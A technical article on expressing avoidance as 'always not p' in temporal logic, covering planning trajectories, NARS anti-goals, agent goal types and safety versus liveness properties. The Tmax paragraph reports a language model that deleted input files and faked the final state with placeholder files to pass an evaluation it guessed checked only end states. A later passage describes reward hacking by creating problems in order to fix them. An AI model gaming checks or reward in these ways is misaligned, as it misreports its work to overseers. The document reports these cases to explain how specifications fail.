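# Representing avoidance as "always not p": safety properties and trajectory constraints

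## Plans, trajectories and linear temporal logic

"Always not p", written □¬p, is a condition on a whole course of events: p must be false at every moment from start to end. Engineers use conditions of this form to specify what a program or robot must never do, and computer scientists class them as safety properties. In artificial intelligence, □¬p is also one way to represent the instruction "avoid p". Another is to treat avoidance as an ordinary goal that contains a negation, so that the agent tries to bring about not-p just as it might try to deliver a parcel. The two representations can lead to quite different behavior, even though they look similar.

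The notation comes from linear temporal logic (LTL), which extends propositional logic with a few operators for time. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, proposed a first version for proving programs correct, including programs such as operating systems, which should never halt and so have no final result to check. Planning researchers adopted the logic because many requirements on a plan concern the states along the way, which a goal about the final state cannot express.

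### A delivery as a planning problem

Automated planning is the part of AI in which a program works out a sequence of actions before an agent carries out any of them. Suppose a robot has to bring a parcel from a depot to a customer's front door. The direct route crosses the customer's lawn. A second route goes along the street and up the drive, and takes one more move.

A planner describes this world with propositions, which are statements that are true or false at a given moment, such as "the robot is at the depot", "the robot is carrying the parcel" and "the parcel is at the door". A state fixes the truth value of every proposition, so n propositions allow at most 2ⁿ states. The customer wants the robot to stay off the lawn, so let p be the proposition "the robot is on the lawn".

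An action has a precondition, which must hold before the agent can perform it, and an effect, which lists what the action changes. Anything the effect doesn't list stays the same. For unloading, the precondition is that the robot is at the door and carrying the parcel, and the effect is that the parcel is at the door and the robot is no longer carrying it.

In classical planning, every action has exactly one result in each state where its precondition holds. A plan is a sequence of actions a₀, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁ in which each action's precondition holds when the action is performed. Running the plan from the initial state s₀ produces a trajectory s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, where each sᵢ₊₁ is the result of performing aᵢ in sᵢ. Logicians call this a trace. *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic* (De Giacomo, Favorito and Fuggitti, 2022) sets up planning in essentially this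 way and counts a plan as a solution when its trajectory satisfies the goal formula. Where actions have uncertain outcomes, a policy (a rule for choosing the next action) replaces the fixed sequence, but each run still produces a trajectory. Agents that learn by trial and error also produce trajectories. *Live LTL Progress Tracking* (Brindise, Langbort and Ornik, 2026) labels each state a learning agent visits with the propositions true there and evaluates temporal formulas on the resulting sequence.

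The shortest plan for the delivery has four actions (load, drive onto the lawn, drive to the door, unload) and therefore five states. The last row of the table tracks one more proposition, that the owner has given permission to cross the lawn. The owner never gives permission in this plan.

| | s₀ | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's place | depot | depot | lawn | door | door |
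| carrying | false | true | true | true | false |
| delivered | false | false | false | false | true |
| p (on the lawn) | false | false | **true** | false | false |
| permission | false | false | false | false | false |

An end-state goal is a condition that the planner checks only in the last state of a plan. Here the natural end-state goal is "delivered", which is true in s₄. The plan that goes by the street also ends with the robot at the door and the parcel delivered. The plan that crosses the grass differs from it at s₂, but their final states are identical, so no end-state goal using these propositions can distinguish them. A planner that looks for the shortest plan will return the one that crosses the grass.

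### The operators

An LTL formula is true or false at a position on a trajectory, and a trajectory as a whole satisfies the formula when it is true at position 0. Everything else follows from a handful of clauses. For a finite trajectory π with last position *last*, De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, give them as follows, where "π, i ⊨ φ" abbreviates "φ is true at position i of π":

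- π, i ⊨ a, for a single proposition a, if and only if a is true in state sᵢ.
- π, i ⊨ ¬φ if and only if φ is not true at i, and π, i ⊨ φ ∧ ψ if and only if both are.
- π, i ⊨ ○φ (next) if and only if i < *last* and π, i+1 ⊨ φ.
- π, i ⊨ φ U ψ (until) if and only if there is some j with i ≤ j ≤ *last* such that π, j ⊨ ψ, and π, k ⊨ φ for every k with i ≤ k < j.

The remaining operators are abbreviations. "Eventually φ", ◇φ, is short for true U φ. Since "true" holds everywhere, this formula requires only that φ hold at some point. "Always φ", □φ, is short for ¬◇¬φ. Weak until, φ W ψ, is short for (φ U ψ) ∨ □φ. Many authors write X, F and G for ○, ◇ and □.

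| Operator | Meaning | Check on the five states |
|---|---|---|
| ○φ, next | φ is true in the following state | ○carrying is true at s₀; ○p is false at s₀ and true at s₁ |
| □φ, always | φ is true now and in every later state | □(p → carrying) is true at s₀, because the robot has the parcel in its one state on the lawn |
| ◇φ, eventually | φ is true now or in some later state | ◇delivered is true at s₀, because of s₄; ◇permission is false |
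| φ U ψ, until | ψ is true now or later, and φ is true in every state before that | ¬delivered U p is true at s₀; ¬p U delivered is false, because p comes first |
| φ W ψ, weak until | as until, except that ψ need never come if φ stays true | ¬p W permission is true at s₃; ¬p U permission is false there |

All of these operators except next cover the present state as well as later ones. If the robot started on the lawn, ◇p would already be true and □¬p already false, whatever it did afterwards.

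The difference between weak and strong until matters directly for avoidance. Most people would say that a robot obeys the instruction "keep off the lawn until the owner gives permission" if it never gets permission and never touches the grass. That trajectory satisfies the weak until but not the strong until, under which a planner would have to include some action that obtains the permission. *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026) states generally that eventually and until need a witness within finite time, while always and weak until hold unless a violation occurs within finite time.

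People who have studied LTL still confuse the weak and strong versions of "until". In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked students on a university logic course and researchers with earlier exposure to LTL to translate formulas into plain English. About half of a class of 57 students read "until" as the weak version, as did two of the 29 researchers, though each researcher answered only a sample of the questions.

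### Where the negation goes

The "not" in "not on the lawn" can go in several places in an LTL formula. The table compares four of them on the five-state trajectory, on one that ends at s₂ with the robot still on the grass, and on the route by the street. De Giacomo and Vardi express "in the last state" in LTL by defining Last as ¬○true, "there is no next state", which on a finite trajectory is true only at the final position.

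| Formula | Meaning | Across the lawn to the door | Stops on the lawn | By the street |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ◇(Last ∧ ¬p) | p is false in the last state | true | false | true |
| ◇¬p | p is false in at least one state | true | true | true |
| ¬□p | p is not true in every state | true | true | true |
| □¬p | p is false in every state | **false** | **false** | true |

Only □¬p rules out the trip across the grass. The robot satisfies ◇¬p at the depot, before it has done anything, and nothing that happens later can change that. The end-state version is between the two in strength, since on any finite trajectory □¬p implies that p is false at the end, which implies ◇¬p. The table contains a counterexample to each converse.

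The rows for ◇¬p and ¬□p agree, and they agree on every trajectory. This follows from the definition □φ ≡ ¬◇¬φ. Putting p for φ and negating both sides gives

¬□p ≡ ¬¬◇¬p ≡ ◇¬p.

Putting ¬p for φ instead gives the equivalence that matters most for avoidance:

□¬p ≡ ¬◇¬¬p ≡ ¬◇p.

"Always not p" and "not eventually p" are the same condition, because p is false in every state exactly when there is no state in which p is true. Logicians call always and eventually duals because a negation can move across either operator if that operator is changed to the other. Moving the negation without changing the operator gives a different condition, so □¬p and ¬□p are not equivalent. *Using temporal logics to express search control knowledge for planning* (Bacchus and Kabanza, 2000) gives a planning example of the duality, □¬holding(C), which is true when there is no point on the timeline at which the robot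 is holding block C.

Another common mistake is to leave out the operator and write only ¬p. This is a legitimate LTL formula, but because evaluation begins at position 0, it means only that the robot does not start on the lawn. Greenman and colleagues found that people made the most mistakes when writing formulas from English. In two rounds with students, 47% of the answers were incorrect, as were 28% in the round with researchers. The most common kind of error was a missing "always", and writing ¬p for □¬p is its simplest form.

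The equivalence of □¬p and ¬◇p also depends on evaluating one trajectory at a time, which is what "linear" means in the logic's name. Lamport (1980), in *"Sometime" is Sometimes "Not Never"*, compared this with a branching reading, on which "always" and "eventually" range over all possible futures from a state. Suppose the drive is icy, and the robot may or may not slide onto the grass. On the branching reading, □¬p is false because the robot slides in one possible future. But ◇p is also false, because it requires a slide in every possible future, so ¬◇p is true and the two formulas have different truth values. On the linear reading, both formulas are false for a run with a slide and true for a run without one.

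De Giacomo and Vardi point out that linear-time formulas concern the runs that actually happen, not those that are possible. LTL can express that the robot unloaded only when the precondition for unloading held, but it cannot express that the robot could have unloaded, or could have crossed the lawn, and did not.

### Infinite and finite trajectories

LTL was originally defined over infinite trajectories, which suits an operating system but not a delivery, which ends. There are two usual ways to adapt LTL to finite trajectories, and the small differences between them are worth knowing before reading a formula in a planning paper.

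One is to extend the trajectory by repeating its final state forever. Lamport treated a halted program this way, and a planner can do the same with a finished plan by repeating s₄. Bauer and Haslum studied this reading for planning in *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited* and showed that every equivalence of standard LTL still holds under it.

The other is to evaluate the formula on the finite sequence itself, as the clauses above do. This version is called LTLf, "LTL on finite traces". De Giacomo, Favorito and Fuggitti think it is often more appropriate for an agent's tasks, because planning tasks need to terminate.

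The two readings differ at the last state. On an infinite trajectory, ¬○p and ○¬p are equivalent because every state has exactly one next state. In LTLf, s₄ has no next state, so ○p and ○¬p are both false there, and only ¬○p is true. No finite trajectory therefore satisfies □○¬p, which someone might write to keep the robot off the lawn at every next step. A second operator, weak next, solves this problem. *LeanLTL* (2025) defines it as true at the end of a finite trajectory, where the ordinary, strong next is false.

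Some formulas that differ over infinite trajectories are equivalent over finite ones. If p means that a robot patrolling a garden forever is on the lawn, □◇¬p means that at every point the robot is off the lawn then or will be later, so it is off the lawn again and again. ◇□¬p means that at some point it leaves the lawn for good. A robot that crosses the lawn every night satisfies the first formula and violates the second. De Giacomo and Vardi show that in LTLf both formulas reduce to a condition on the last state. Here the condition is that the robot does not finish on the lawn, so over a finite plan both formulas express an end-state goal.

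□¬p itself does not collapse in this way. Whether one repeats the last state or stops at it, the formula is true exactly when p is false in each of s₀, …, sₙ. But repeating the last state assumes that nothing changes after the plan ends, while LTLf makes no such assumption and its "always" covers only the trajectory. If the robot unloads the parcel, the plan ends, and the robot then rolls backwards onto the grass, the plan's trajectory still satisfies □¬p.

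## How "avoid p" goes wrong as a negated goal

The formula ◇¬p is too weak to express "avoid p", because it accepts trajectories on which p happens. A negated goal can also prompt needless action, because an agent given the goal "not p" looks for actions that lead to not-p, even when the best way to avoid p is to do nothing. Minsky (1994), in *Negative Expertise*, observed that people sometimes take positive measures against accidents but mostly just avoid actions that might cause trouble.

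### The light and the button

In *Anti-Goal Reasoning*, Xu (2026) describes an agent that has the goal "not hurt" but presses a button likely to hurt it. The agent is a Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), a program that reasons in Non-Axiomatic Logic, which Pei Wang developed for systems that have to act with too little knowledge and computing time.

A NARS program attaches two numbers to every statement it stores. If w pieces of evidence bear on the statement and w⁺ of them support it, then

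frequency f = w⁺ / w, and confidence c = w / (w + k),

where k is a constant, usually 1. Frequency is the share of the evidence in favor, and confidence grows with the total amount. With k = 1, a confidence of 0.99 corresponds to 99 pieces of evidence.

*Goal and Operation*, a set of course notes on NARS, defines a goal as an event the system desires to realize. The strength of the desire is the extent to which the event implies a "virtual" desired event, which designers use in definitions but the program never stores. Xu writes the virtual event as D̃ and the goal as G!, so the strength of G! is the truth value of G ⇒ D̃, "G leads to the desired state". The program then reasons backward from its goals. If A leads to C and C is a goal, A becomes a goal too, as a means to C.

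The example rests on three assumptions:

- **A1.** If A leads to C and the system is to realize C, it should be able to conclude that it should realize A.
- **A2.** If A leads to C and the system is to avoid C, it should be able to conclude that it should avoid A.
- **A3.** "Avoid G" means ¬G!, an ordinary goal with a negation in it.

A1 is the usual backward reasoning, and Xu regards A2 as self-evident. NARS developers have usually followed A3 as a convention but rarely stated it.

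The agent starts with two beliefs about the button and one goal:

- **P1.** (light, press) ⇒ hurt ⟨0.7; 0.99⟩. Pressing while the light is on often leads to hurt.
- **P2.** press ⇒ ¬hurt ⟨0.9; 0.99⟩. Pressing in general usually leads to no hurt.
- **G1.** ¬hurt! ⟨1.0; 0.99⟩. The agent is to avoid hurt, written according to A3.

The two beliefs are compatible. If the button hurts only when the light is on, both are correct when the light is on for one press in seven. A sensible agent would leave the button alone under the light, and would have no need to press it at other times. But the assumptions lead somewhere else:

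1. Pressing usually leads to ¬hurt (P2), and ¬hurt is a goal (G1), so by A1 pressing becomes a goal, press!. The light plays no part in this step.
2. While the light is off, the agent has a reason to press and no reason not to. It presses.
3. When the light comes on, P1 and A2 supply a reason not to press.
4. The reason to press inherits a frequency of 0.9 from P2, while the reason not to press inherits only 0.7 from P1. The agent may therefore press under the light as well.

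The mistake of pressing when the light is on depends on the numbers. If P2 had a frequency of 0.6, the reason not to press would be stronger than the reason to press. An agent that gave priority to the belief that best matches its present situation would also hold back, because the light is part of P1 but not P2. Neither change would stop the agent from pressing when the light is off. It presses then because the absence of hurt usually follows a press, but P2 contains no information about what happens when the agent doesn't press, and hurt might be just as rare in that case.

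### Two places for the negation

Xu traces the trouble to an ambiguity in A3. A goal G! is the statement G ⇒ D̃, and someone who wants to negate it can attach the negation to either side:

- (¬G) ⇒ D̃: the absence of G contributes to the desired state.
- G ⇒ (¬D̃): G contributes to the opposite of the desired state.

If the negation applies to the event, anything that leads to ¬G gains support, because X ⇒ ¬G and (¬G) ⇒ D̃ give X ⇒ D̃. This is how pressing became a goal. The inference is reasonable when ¬G is something to bring about, as when a person with a headache looks for a way to end it. If the negation applies to the desired state, there is a reason against anything that leads to G, and an action that leads to ¬G gains no direct support. A designer who writes ¬hurt! under A3 means that hurt is bad, but the program treats the absence of hurt as something to produce.

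Earlier versions of the logic could not express that G is bad in this sense, because D̃ was only a virtual term and had no defined negation. Xu introduces ¬D̃ as the opposite of the desired state and gives avoidance its own kind of sentence, the anti-goal, written G¡ with an inverted exclamation mark. Its strength is the truth value of G ⇒ ¬D̃. Goals and anti-goals then have parallel rules, where ⊢ means "the system may conclude":

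{A ⇒ C, C!} ⊢ A!

{A ⇒ C, C¡} ⊢ A¡

With hurt¡ in place of ¬hurt!, P1 produces an anti-goal for pressing under the light. P2 no longer turns pressing into a goal in one step, because P2's consequence is ¬hurt and the anti-goal concerns hurt. If the system has no evidence either way about an event, the confidence is 0 and the event remains neither a goal nor an anti-goal.

But the new rules still allow an indirect derivation of press!. Xu makes goals and anti-goals exact opposites, so the program can turn one into the other by swapping the evidence for and against. Non-Axiomatic Logic also treats "pressing leads to no hurt", at frequency 0.9, as equivalent to "pressing leads to hurt" at frequency 0.1. The standard deduction function combines two premises into

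f = f₁f₂, c = f₁f₂c₁c₂.

The function gives press¡ ⟨0.1; 0.10⟩ when applied to that belief and hurt¡ ⟨1.0; 0.99⟩. Swapping the evidence then gives press! ⟨0.9; 0.10⟩. The same function applied to the negated goal gives press! ⟨0.9; 0.88⟩, so using an anti-goal instead keeps the frequency at 0.9 but lowers the confidence from 0.88 to 0.10.

That is enough to correct the agent's behavior under the light, where P1 leads to press¡ ⟨0.7; 0.48⟩, which has much more evidence behind it. With the light off, only the weak goal to press remains, and whether the agent acts on it depends on how much support it requires. In Xu's account, the system acts only on sufficient support, but Xu doesn't specify how much is enough.

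### Prevention

Some harms will happen unless the agent does something about them, and an anti-goal for the harm does not by itself pick out an action that would stop it. Xu therefore adds an operation called "prevent". An anti-goal for G is equivalent to a goal of preventing G, and a goal G is equivalent to an anti-goal for preventing G:

prevent(G)! ≡ G¡, and prevent(G)¡ ≡ G!

The agent still has to find out which actions prevent which events. Xu uses a rule that compares acting with not acting. If, in condition C, event R does not occur when the agent does A but occurs when it doesn't do A, the system may conclude that doing A in condition C prevents R. In Xu's example, equipment in a hot room stays cool with the fan on and overheats with it off, which gives reason to think that the fan prevents overheating.

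The negated goal left out this comparison, and the light-and-button beliefs cover only half of it. Pressing usually leads to no hurt, but nothing suggests that hurt follows when the agent doesn't press, so pressing does not count as prevention. The comparison relies on observed regularities, which can mislead. If someone always opens a window when turning on the fan, the rule may attribute the window's effect to the fan.

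### Xu's four case studies

Xu built a minimal system and ran it in four settings, each with a light, a button and either food or hurt. Every run lasted 160 working cycles. In the first 80, which Xu calls motor babbling, the system tried both pressing and not pressing the button. In the last 80, its conclusions about the button determined what it did. Xu counted +1 for each occurrence of food and −1 for each occurrence of hurt, but used this score only to check the system's behavior, and the goals and anti-goals did not depend on it.

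| Xu's name for the case | Given | What happens when the light is on | Derived | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do to Realize | food! | Food follows a press | press! | presses |
| Not Do to Avoid | hurt¡ | Hurt follows a press | press¡ | does nothing |
| Do to Avoid | hurt¡ | Hurt follows unless the system presses | press! | presses |
| Not Do to Realize | food! | Food follows unless the system presses | press¡ | does nothing |

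The system reached the expected conclusion in all four cases. After the exploratory phase, the score kept rising in the two food cases and became nearly flat in the two hurt cases.

Do to Avoid takes the most steps. The system first learns that hurt follows the light, so it anticipates hurt whenever the light comes on. When it happens to press, no hurt follows, and it records the failed expectation as an observation of ¬hurt. One such observation gives only a weak belief (confidence 0.31 in Xu's worked example) that pressing under the light leads to ¬hurt. As evidence accumulates on both pressing and not pressing, the contrast rule produces the belief that pressing prevents hurt. Hurt¡ then becomes a goal to prevent hurt, and pressing becomes a goal as the means.

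Xu connects these extra steps with a 2012 experiment by Guitart-Masip and colleagues. People learned more easily to act to gain a reward and to hold back to avoid a punishment than to act to avoid a punishment or hold back to gain a reward. The result fits Xu's account, although the two papers propose very different mechanisms for it.

The case studies show that the rules can produce all four combinations of motive and behavior, which was Xu's stated aim. They are weaker evidence that anti-goals solve the original problem. In every case the light determines the outcome, so the beliefs approach a frequency of 1.0. Xu never reran the example with its competing beliefs at 0.7 and 0.9, or ran the old negated goal for comparison. Xu also supplied the contrast rule in advance, with a truth value of ⟨1.0; 0.99⟩, so the system did not discover it for itself. Most of the loss in the hurt cases came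 from the first 80 cycles, so the system learned what to avoid partly by getting hurt.

A reinforcement learning agent needs a different kind of protection against needless acts. It usually takes the available action with the highest expected total reward, so, as Xu points out, it will take the least bad action even if every option has a negative value. It can do nothing only if the designer has included that as an option, whereas Xu's system does nothing by default.

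### Goal types in agent programming

Programmers and software engineers had separated several kinds of goal long before Xu's paper. van Lamsweerde, in *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, a survey from 2001, sorts goals by the behavior they require over time. With p as the property in question, and leaving aside the exceptions that the survey allows for maintain and avoid goals, the four main types are:

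| Type | Requirement | In LTL |
|---|---|---|
| Achieve | p is true in some future state | ◇p |
| Cease | p is false in some future state | ◇¬p |
| Maintain | p is true in every future state | □p |
| Avoid | p is false in every future state | □¬p |

Achieve and cease goals generate behavior, while maintain and avoid goals restrict it. The convention behind Xu's example treats an avoid goal like a cease goal.

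Definitions of "goal" often favor the kinds that generate behavior. Many agent programs follow the belief-desire-intention approach, in which a programmer specifies an agent's beliefs, goals and plans. *Intention Progression with Temporally Extended Goals* describes these goals as states of the environment that the agent is trying to bring about. Van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff (2008), in *Goals in Agent Systems*, proposed a broader definition that covers whole courses of events, but they kept the condition that the agent has chosen to put effort into bringing them about. Braubach and Pokahr, in *Representing Long-Term and Interest BDI Goals*, found even this too narrow, because with an avoidance goal, doing nothing could be better than any available action.

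A goal's type also affects how long it lasts. In the architecture of van Riemsdijk and colleagues, an achievement goal has a success condition and a failure condition, and the agent drops the goal as soon as it believes either holds. If the success condition is already true when the goal becomes active, the agent drops the goal at once. This makes sense for a delivery, since a robot that finds the parcel already at the door has nothing left to do.

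Dastani, van Riemsdijk and Winikoff (2011), in *Rich Goal Types in Agent Programming*, show how agents handle the goals ◇φ (eventually φ) and □φ (always φ) when φ already holds. An agent with the active goal ◇φ that believes φ drops the goal without replacing it. An agent with the active goal □φ also drops the original goal, but adopts a basic maintenance goal that lasts indefinitely. Braubach and Pokahr point out that testing whether a goal is already satisfied works for achievement goals but doesn't carry over directly to maintenance goals.

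A goal that a program labels "maintenance" may not keep its condition true. A proactive maintenance goal requires the agent to anticipate violations and avoid them, sometimes by not taking an action. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues found this hard to express in their architecture and implemented the reactive kind, in which the agent waits for a violation and then repairs it. They write it as □(¬φ → ◇φ). With ¬p for φ, this becomes □(p → ◇¬p), which is equivalent to □◇¬p because ◇¬p is true in any state where p is false. A robot meant to avoid the lawn can therefore satisfy the goal while crossing the lawn every night, as long as it always leaves.

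### Five test cases

Five situations show how a negated goal can misrepresent "avoid p". A representation of avoidance handles a situation correctly if it gives the agent no reason to behave as the last column describes and counts that behavior as a violation where p would occur.

| Case | Situation | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful act | The light is on, and the agent holds both beliefs about the button | It presses |
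| Needless act | The light is off, and nothing suggests that hurt will follow if the agent does nothing | It presses in order to avoid hurt |
| Passing violation | p is false at the start, and the agent can cause p and undo it before the end | It lets p happen on the way |
| Dropped goal | p is false when the agent receives the instruction | It discards the instruction as fulfilled and later causes p |
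| Manufactured removal | p is false, and the agent gets credit each time p changes from true to false | It causes p in order to end it |

The harmful act and the needless act come directly from Xu's example. They need separate tests because a system can handle one correctly but not the other. For example, an agent that always trusted the more specific belief would get only one right.

A passing violation, such as the delivery across the lawn, is a construction based on a standard distinction in planning. *Initial States and Goals*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, uses "achievement goal" for a goal about the end state and contrasts it with a maintenance goal, which must be true in every state the agent passes through.

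*Tmax* (2026), which presents a method for training language models to do command-line tasks, reports an incident close to this. One trained model accidentally deleted the original documents it was meant to process. It wrote in its reasoning that the evaluation probably checked the final state, then created placeholder files under the old names and filled in the required results by hand. The attempt scored 0. The model treated the final state as the only one that mattered, though this isn't a pure passing violation because the originals were never restored.

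The dropped goal is also a constructed example, combining the instruction "avoid p" with the drop rule of van Riemsdijk and colleagues. Since ◇¬p is already true at the depot, the robot drops the goal and plans its delivery without it. In a passing violation the robot still has to leave the grass, but after dropping the goal it may finish there.

This drop rule would partly repair Xu's example. An agent that discarded "not hurt" whenever it wasn't being hurt would have no reason to press the button needlessly, but it would also have no reason to leave the button alone when the light came on. Keeping the goal wouldn't solve this, because the goal would give the agent a reason to press.

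A designer might try to avoid both problems by rewarding only changes from p to not-p, so that the agent gets nothing when not-p already holds. The agent can then earn reward by making p true and undoing it. A robot that steps onto the grass and off again n times is rewarded n times, while one that stays on the drive gets nothing. This case adapts an example from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), in which a robot rewarded for cleaning up messes might create work for itself to earn more.

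*AI Finds A Way* (2026) classes behavior of this general kind as reward hacking, in which an agent finds an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. The paper distinguishes flawed reward signals from learning environments with bugs or missing constraints, though it notes that the boundary is fuzzy. The robot doesn't need a bug to create p and then remove it for reward. It does end p each time, and the fault lies in rewarding the removal of p when the designer wanted p never to occur.

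## Safety properties and eventuality goals

If p means that the robot is on the grass, a single step onto the grass permanently violates □¬p. But a robot with the goal ◇delivered can still succeed after many wrong turns. Computer scientists use this difference to classify requirements in general, and they call □¬p a safety property and ◇delivered a liveness property.

### Definitions

*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) describes a safety property as one stating that something will not happen, and a liveness property as one stating that something must happen. Its examples are two parts of a program's correctness: the program never stops with the wrong output (safety), and it eventually stops (liveness).

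Exact definitions came in the 1980s. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a property as the set of infinite trajectories that meet some requirement. Let Φ be a property, α a finite sequence of states and β an infinite one, and write αβ for the trajectory α followed by β.

- Φ is a safety property if every trajectory outside Φ has a finite beginning α such that αβ is outside Φ for every β.
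- Φ is a liveness property if for every finite α there is some β such that αβ is in Φ.

Kupferman and Vardi, in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, call a finite sequence a bad prefix for a property if every continuation of it violates the property. A safety property is one for which every violating sequence starts with a bad prefix, and a liveness property is one that has no bad prefixes. On the route across the lawn, s₀, s₁, s₂ is a bad prefix for □¬p because the robot is on the grass in s₂. The sequence s₀, s₁ is not a bad prefix, because the robot could still take the street.

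These definitions cover all sequences of states, including those that the robot's actions could never produce. If the battery dies on the street, the trajectory so far is still not a bad prefix for ◇delivered, because in some sequence of states that begins this way, the parcel is delivered later. Likewise, if the robot is sliding toward the grass and cannot stop, the trajectory is not a bad prefix for □¬p until the robot reaches the grass.

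### The decomposition theorem

Many requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties. One example is ¬p U delivered, which means "stay off the lawn until the parcel is delivered, and do deliver it". A robot that crosses the lawn before delivering the parcel produces a bad prefix, so the requirement is not a liveness property. A robot that waits at the depot forever also violates the requirement but never produces a bad prefix, so the requirement is not a safety property either.

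Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof uses topology, where safety properties are the closed sets and liveness properties the dense ones. The idea also works without topology, using a construction that Manolios and Trefler (2003), in *A Lattice-Theoretic Characterization of Safety and Liveness*, spell out:

1. Let Safe(Φ) be the set of trajectories that contain no bad prefix for Φ. It includes all of Φ. It is a safety property, because any trajectory outside it contains a bad prefix, and so does every other trajectory with the same beginning.
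2. Let Live(Φ) contain every trajectory in Φ and every trajectory outside Safe(Φ).
3. A trajectory in both sets must be in Φ, since the only other members of Live(Φ) are outside Safe(Φ). Conversely, every trajectory in Φ is in both.
4. Live(Φ) is a liveness property. Take any finite α. If some continuation puts αβ in Φ, then αβ is in Live(Φ). If none does, α is a bad prefix for Φ, so every αβ is outside Safe(Φ) and therefore in Live(Φ).

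For ¬p U delivered, Safe(Φ) is the weak until, ¬p W delivered, and Live(Φ) is ◇(p ∨ delivered). In the lecture slides *Formal Specification*, Tripakis (2019) splits p U q using the simpler liveness property "eventually q", which here would be ◇delivered. Intersecting either liveness property with Safe(Φ) gives ¬p U delivered, so the liveness part is not unique.

Alpern and Schneider also proved a stranger result: whenever there are at least two possible states, every property is the intersection of two liveness properties. For □¬p, one such pair is

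(□¬p ∨ ◇□p) ∧ (□¬p ∨ ◇□¬p).

A robot that has touched the grass can still satisfy the left-hand condition by staying on the grass forever, or the right-hand one by leaving it forever, but it can't do both. A mistake can therefore make it impossible to satisfy two requirements together while leaving each achievable on its own.

### "Always not p" compared with "eventually q"

Boker, Henzinger and colleagues (2023) write in *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* that a finite prefix can always falsify a safety property but never a liveness property. On an infinite trajectory, an observer who watches the robot long enough will catch any violation of □¬p but can never confirm that the robot will stay off the lawn. By contrast, the observer can confirm ◇q as soon as q happens but can never refute it.

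This reversal follows because □¬p is equivalent to ¬◇p, so a bad prefix of "never p" is a good prefix of "eventually p", meaning a beginning that guarantees it. Kupferman and Vardi call a property co-safe if every trajectory that satisfies it has a good prefix. Not every liveness property is co-safe. For example, no finite observation can confirm or refute □◇q, "q holds infinitely often".

A violation of □¬p also cannot be undone. Leaving the lawn changes the states after s₂ but not s₂ itself. By contrast, a robot that has driven the wrong way has lost time but can still satisfy ◇delivered.

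An agent finishes the goal ◇q once q has happened. Its later actions cannot affect whether the goal is satisfied, so it can drop the goal without harm. An agent with the goal □¬p never reaches a point on an infinite trajectory where the goal is complete, so the drop rule for achievement goals fails for avoidance. The goal □¬p also does not require the agent to bring anything about, and the agent can often satisfy it by doing nothing.

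Engineers prove the two kinds of property differently. For □¬p they look for an invariant, a statement that is true in every state of every run. Suppose a control program always sends the robot from the depot to the street, then up the drive to the door. The same program would send a robot in the back garden across the lawn, but the robot never goes there. To prove □¬p, let I be "the robot is at the depot, on the street, on the drive or at the door". I is true at the start, every step from a state where I is true keeps it true, and I implies ¬p.

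The statement ¬p would not work in place of I, because it is true in the back garden and false one step later. Lamport (2024) explains in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* that an inductive invariant must remain true after a step from any state that satisfies it, including states that no run reaches. Much of the work in such a proof is finding a statement strong enough to meet this condition.

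To prove ◇delivered, engineers use a quantity that decreases, such as the number of actions left. On the street route, the robot starts with five (load, drive to the street, drive up the drive, drive to the door, unload). Each action lowers the number by one, and it can't fall below zero, so the robot delivers the parcel, provided it keeps acting. Lamport (1993), in *Verification and Specification of Concurrent Programs*, calls assumptions of this kind fairness requirements. Under weak fairness, for example, an action that stays possible without interruption must eventually happen. The proof of □¬p needs no such assumption, because a robot that stops on the street forever still satisfies I.

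### Harder cases

The wording of a requirement does not reliably indicate its class. The table assumes infinite trajectories and gives the shortest kind of bad prefix where one exists.

| Requirement | Formula | Class | Bad prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| p is false at some point | ◇¬p | liveness | none |
| q within ten steps | q ∨ ○q ∨ … ∨ ○¹⁰q | safety | eleven states without q |
| No p until permission, which may never come | ¬p W permission | safety | p with no permission so far |
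| No p until permission, which must come | ¬p U permission | neither | p with no permission so far |
| Every request is answered | □(request → ◇answer) | liveness | none |
| p in at most one state | ¬◇(p ∧ ○◇p) | safety | a second state with p |

The negated goal ◇¬p is a liveness property, while □¬p is a safety property, even though both contain ¬p. "Every request is answered", written □(request → ◇answer), begins with "always" but is also a liveness property, because an answer can still arrive however long the wait has been. If the answer had to come in the next state, □(request → ○answer), the requirement would be a safety property.

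"q within ten steps" is a safety property, even though it requires the agent to achieve something, because no later event can undo a missed deadline. An agent therefore cannot satisfy every safety property by doing nothing. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, noted that a response within a set time has many characteristics of safety, while a response at some unspecified time is a classic liveness property. Requiring q by a deadline is also stronger than requiring it eventually. A robot that may wait any finite number of steps before unloading satisfies ◇delivered on every run, but no single deadline covers all of its runs.

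"p at most once" can mean at most one state or at most one visit. The formula in the table counts states, so a robot that spends two consecutive states on the lawn violates it during a single crossing. The formula ¬p W (p W □¬p) counts visits instead: the robot is off the lawn, then perhaps on it for a while, then off it for good. Both versions are safety properties. If an engineer starts recording the robot's position twice as often, one crossing may fill two states instead of one, which violates the version that counts states but not the version that counts visits. Lamport calls a formula invariant under stuttering if finite repetitions of states never change its truth value. The version that counts visits and □¬p are invariant under stuttering, but the version that counts states and the ten-step deadline are not.

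Adding a variable can turn a safety property about order into an "always" condition. Let g become true when the owner gives permission and stay true from then on. Then ¬p W permission is equivalent to □(p → g), which an engineer can check one state at a time. Lamport observes that extra variables can turn any safety property into an invariant in this way. Kupferman and Vardi use the same idea to reduce checking safety properties to searching for a reachable bad state, although the extra state to track can become very large.

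### What the word "safety" covers

Lamport took the names "safety" and "liveness" from the theory of Petri nets, a way of modeling systems with several processes, and he did not mention harm in his 1977 definition. Safety came to be described informally as the requirement that "something bad" never happens. But Alpern and Schneider require only that the "bad thing", if it happens, happens at an identifiable point.

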